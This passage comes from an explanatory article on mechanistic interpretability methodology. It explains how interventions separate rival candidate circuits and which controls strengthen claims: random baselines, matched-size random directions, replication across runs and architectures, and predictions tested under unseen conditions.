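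Such edits can also rule out candidate circuits. If we run the network on (0, 0) and set h₃ to 1, the output changes to "true". The first circuit does not contain h₃, so it predicts no change. Setting h₁ to 1 rules out the second circuit in the same way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves a similar result for a network in which two copies of the input feed an "or" gate. Three circuits pass the ordinary test, and two remain if we prefer the smallest. If we instead force each copy to fixed values, only the circuit that contains both copies remains.

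In that example, the researchers knew which edits would separate the candidates. In a large network, nobody knows this in advance, and backup pathways may matter only for some inputs. Méloux and colleagues therefore suggest combining several kinds of evidence and using stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the components it leaves out. If researchers still cannot separate the candidates, they can report all of them.

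### Controls to look for

Comparing a trained network with a random one can rule out the possibility that the architecture, the input or the analysis method produced the result without any learning. The best comparison randomises only the part being tested, as the Pythia test did by keeping the embeddings. The comparison can also reveal a problem with the measure, as when an untrained Othello network outscored a trained one in Vafa and colleagues' study.

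A control that uses random directions of matched size rules out the possibility that any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect. The folding studies used this control in their steering experiments. The sizes have to match because a large enough push in almost any direction will change a network's output.

Finding the same mechanism in further training runs rules out an accident of one random start. Ideally, researchers repeat the interventions too, since similar-looking parts may do different jobs. In the four additional Sokoban networks, though, researchers mostly checked the structure. If the evidence comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), they should retrain that as well.

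Finding the same mechanism in a second architecture shows that it doesn't depend on one particular design. Kitouni and colleagues' helix needs this test because ordinary attention led to a different solution. Not finding the helix in another architecture would limit how widely the result applies, but would not refute it in the original network.

Testing predictions under unseen conditions rules out explanations that fit only the cases used to find them, such as the alignment maps that failed on new names. These tests are most informative when rival explanations predict different results and the researchers state the prediction beforehand. For example, the clock and pizza formulas imply different errors in a network reduced to a single circle, so researchers can use the errors to tell which of the two algorithms the network uses.
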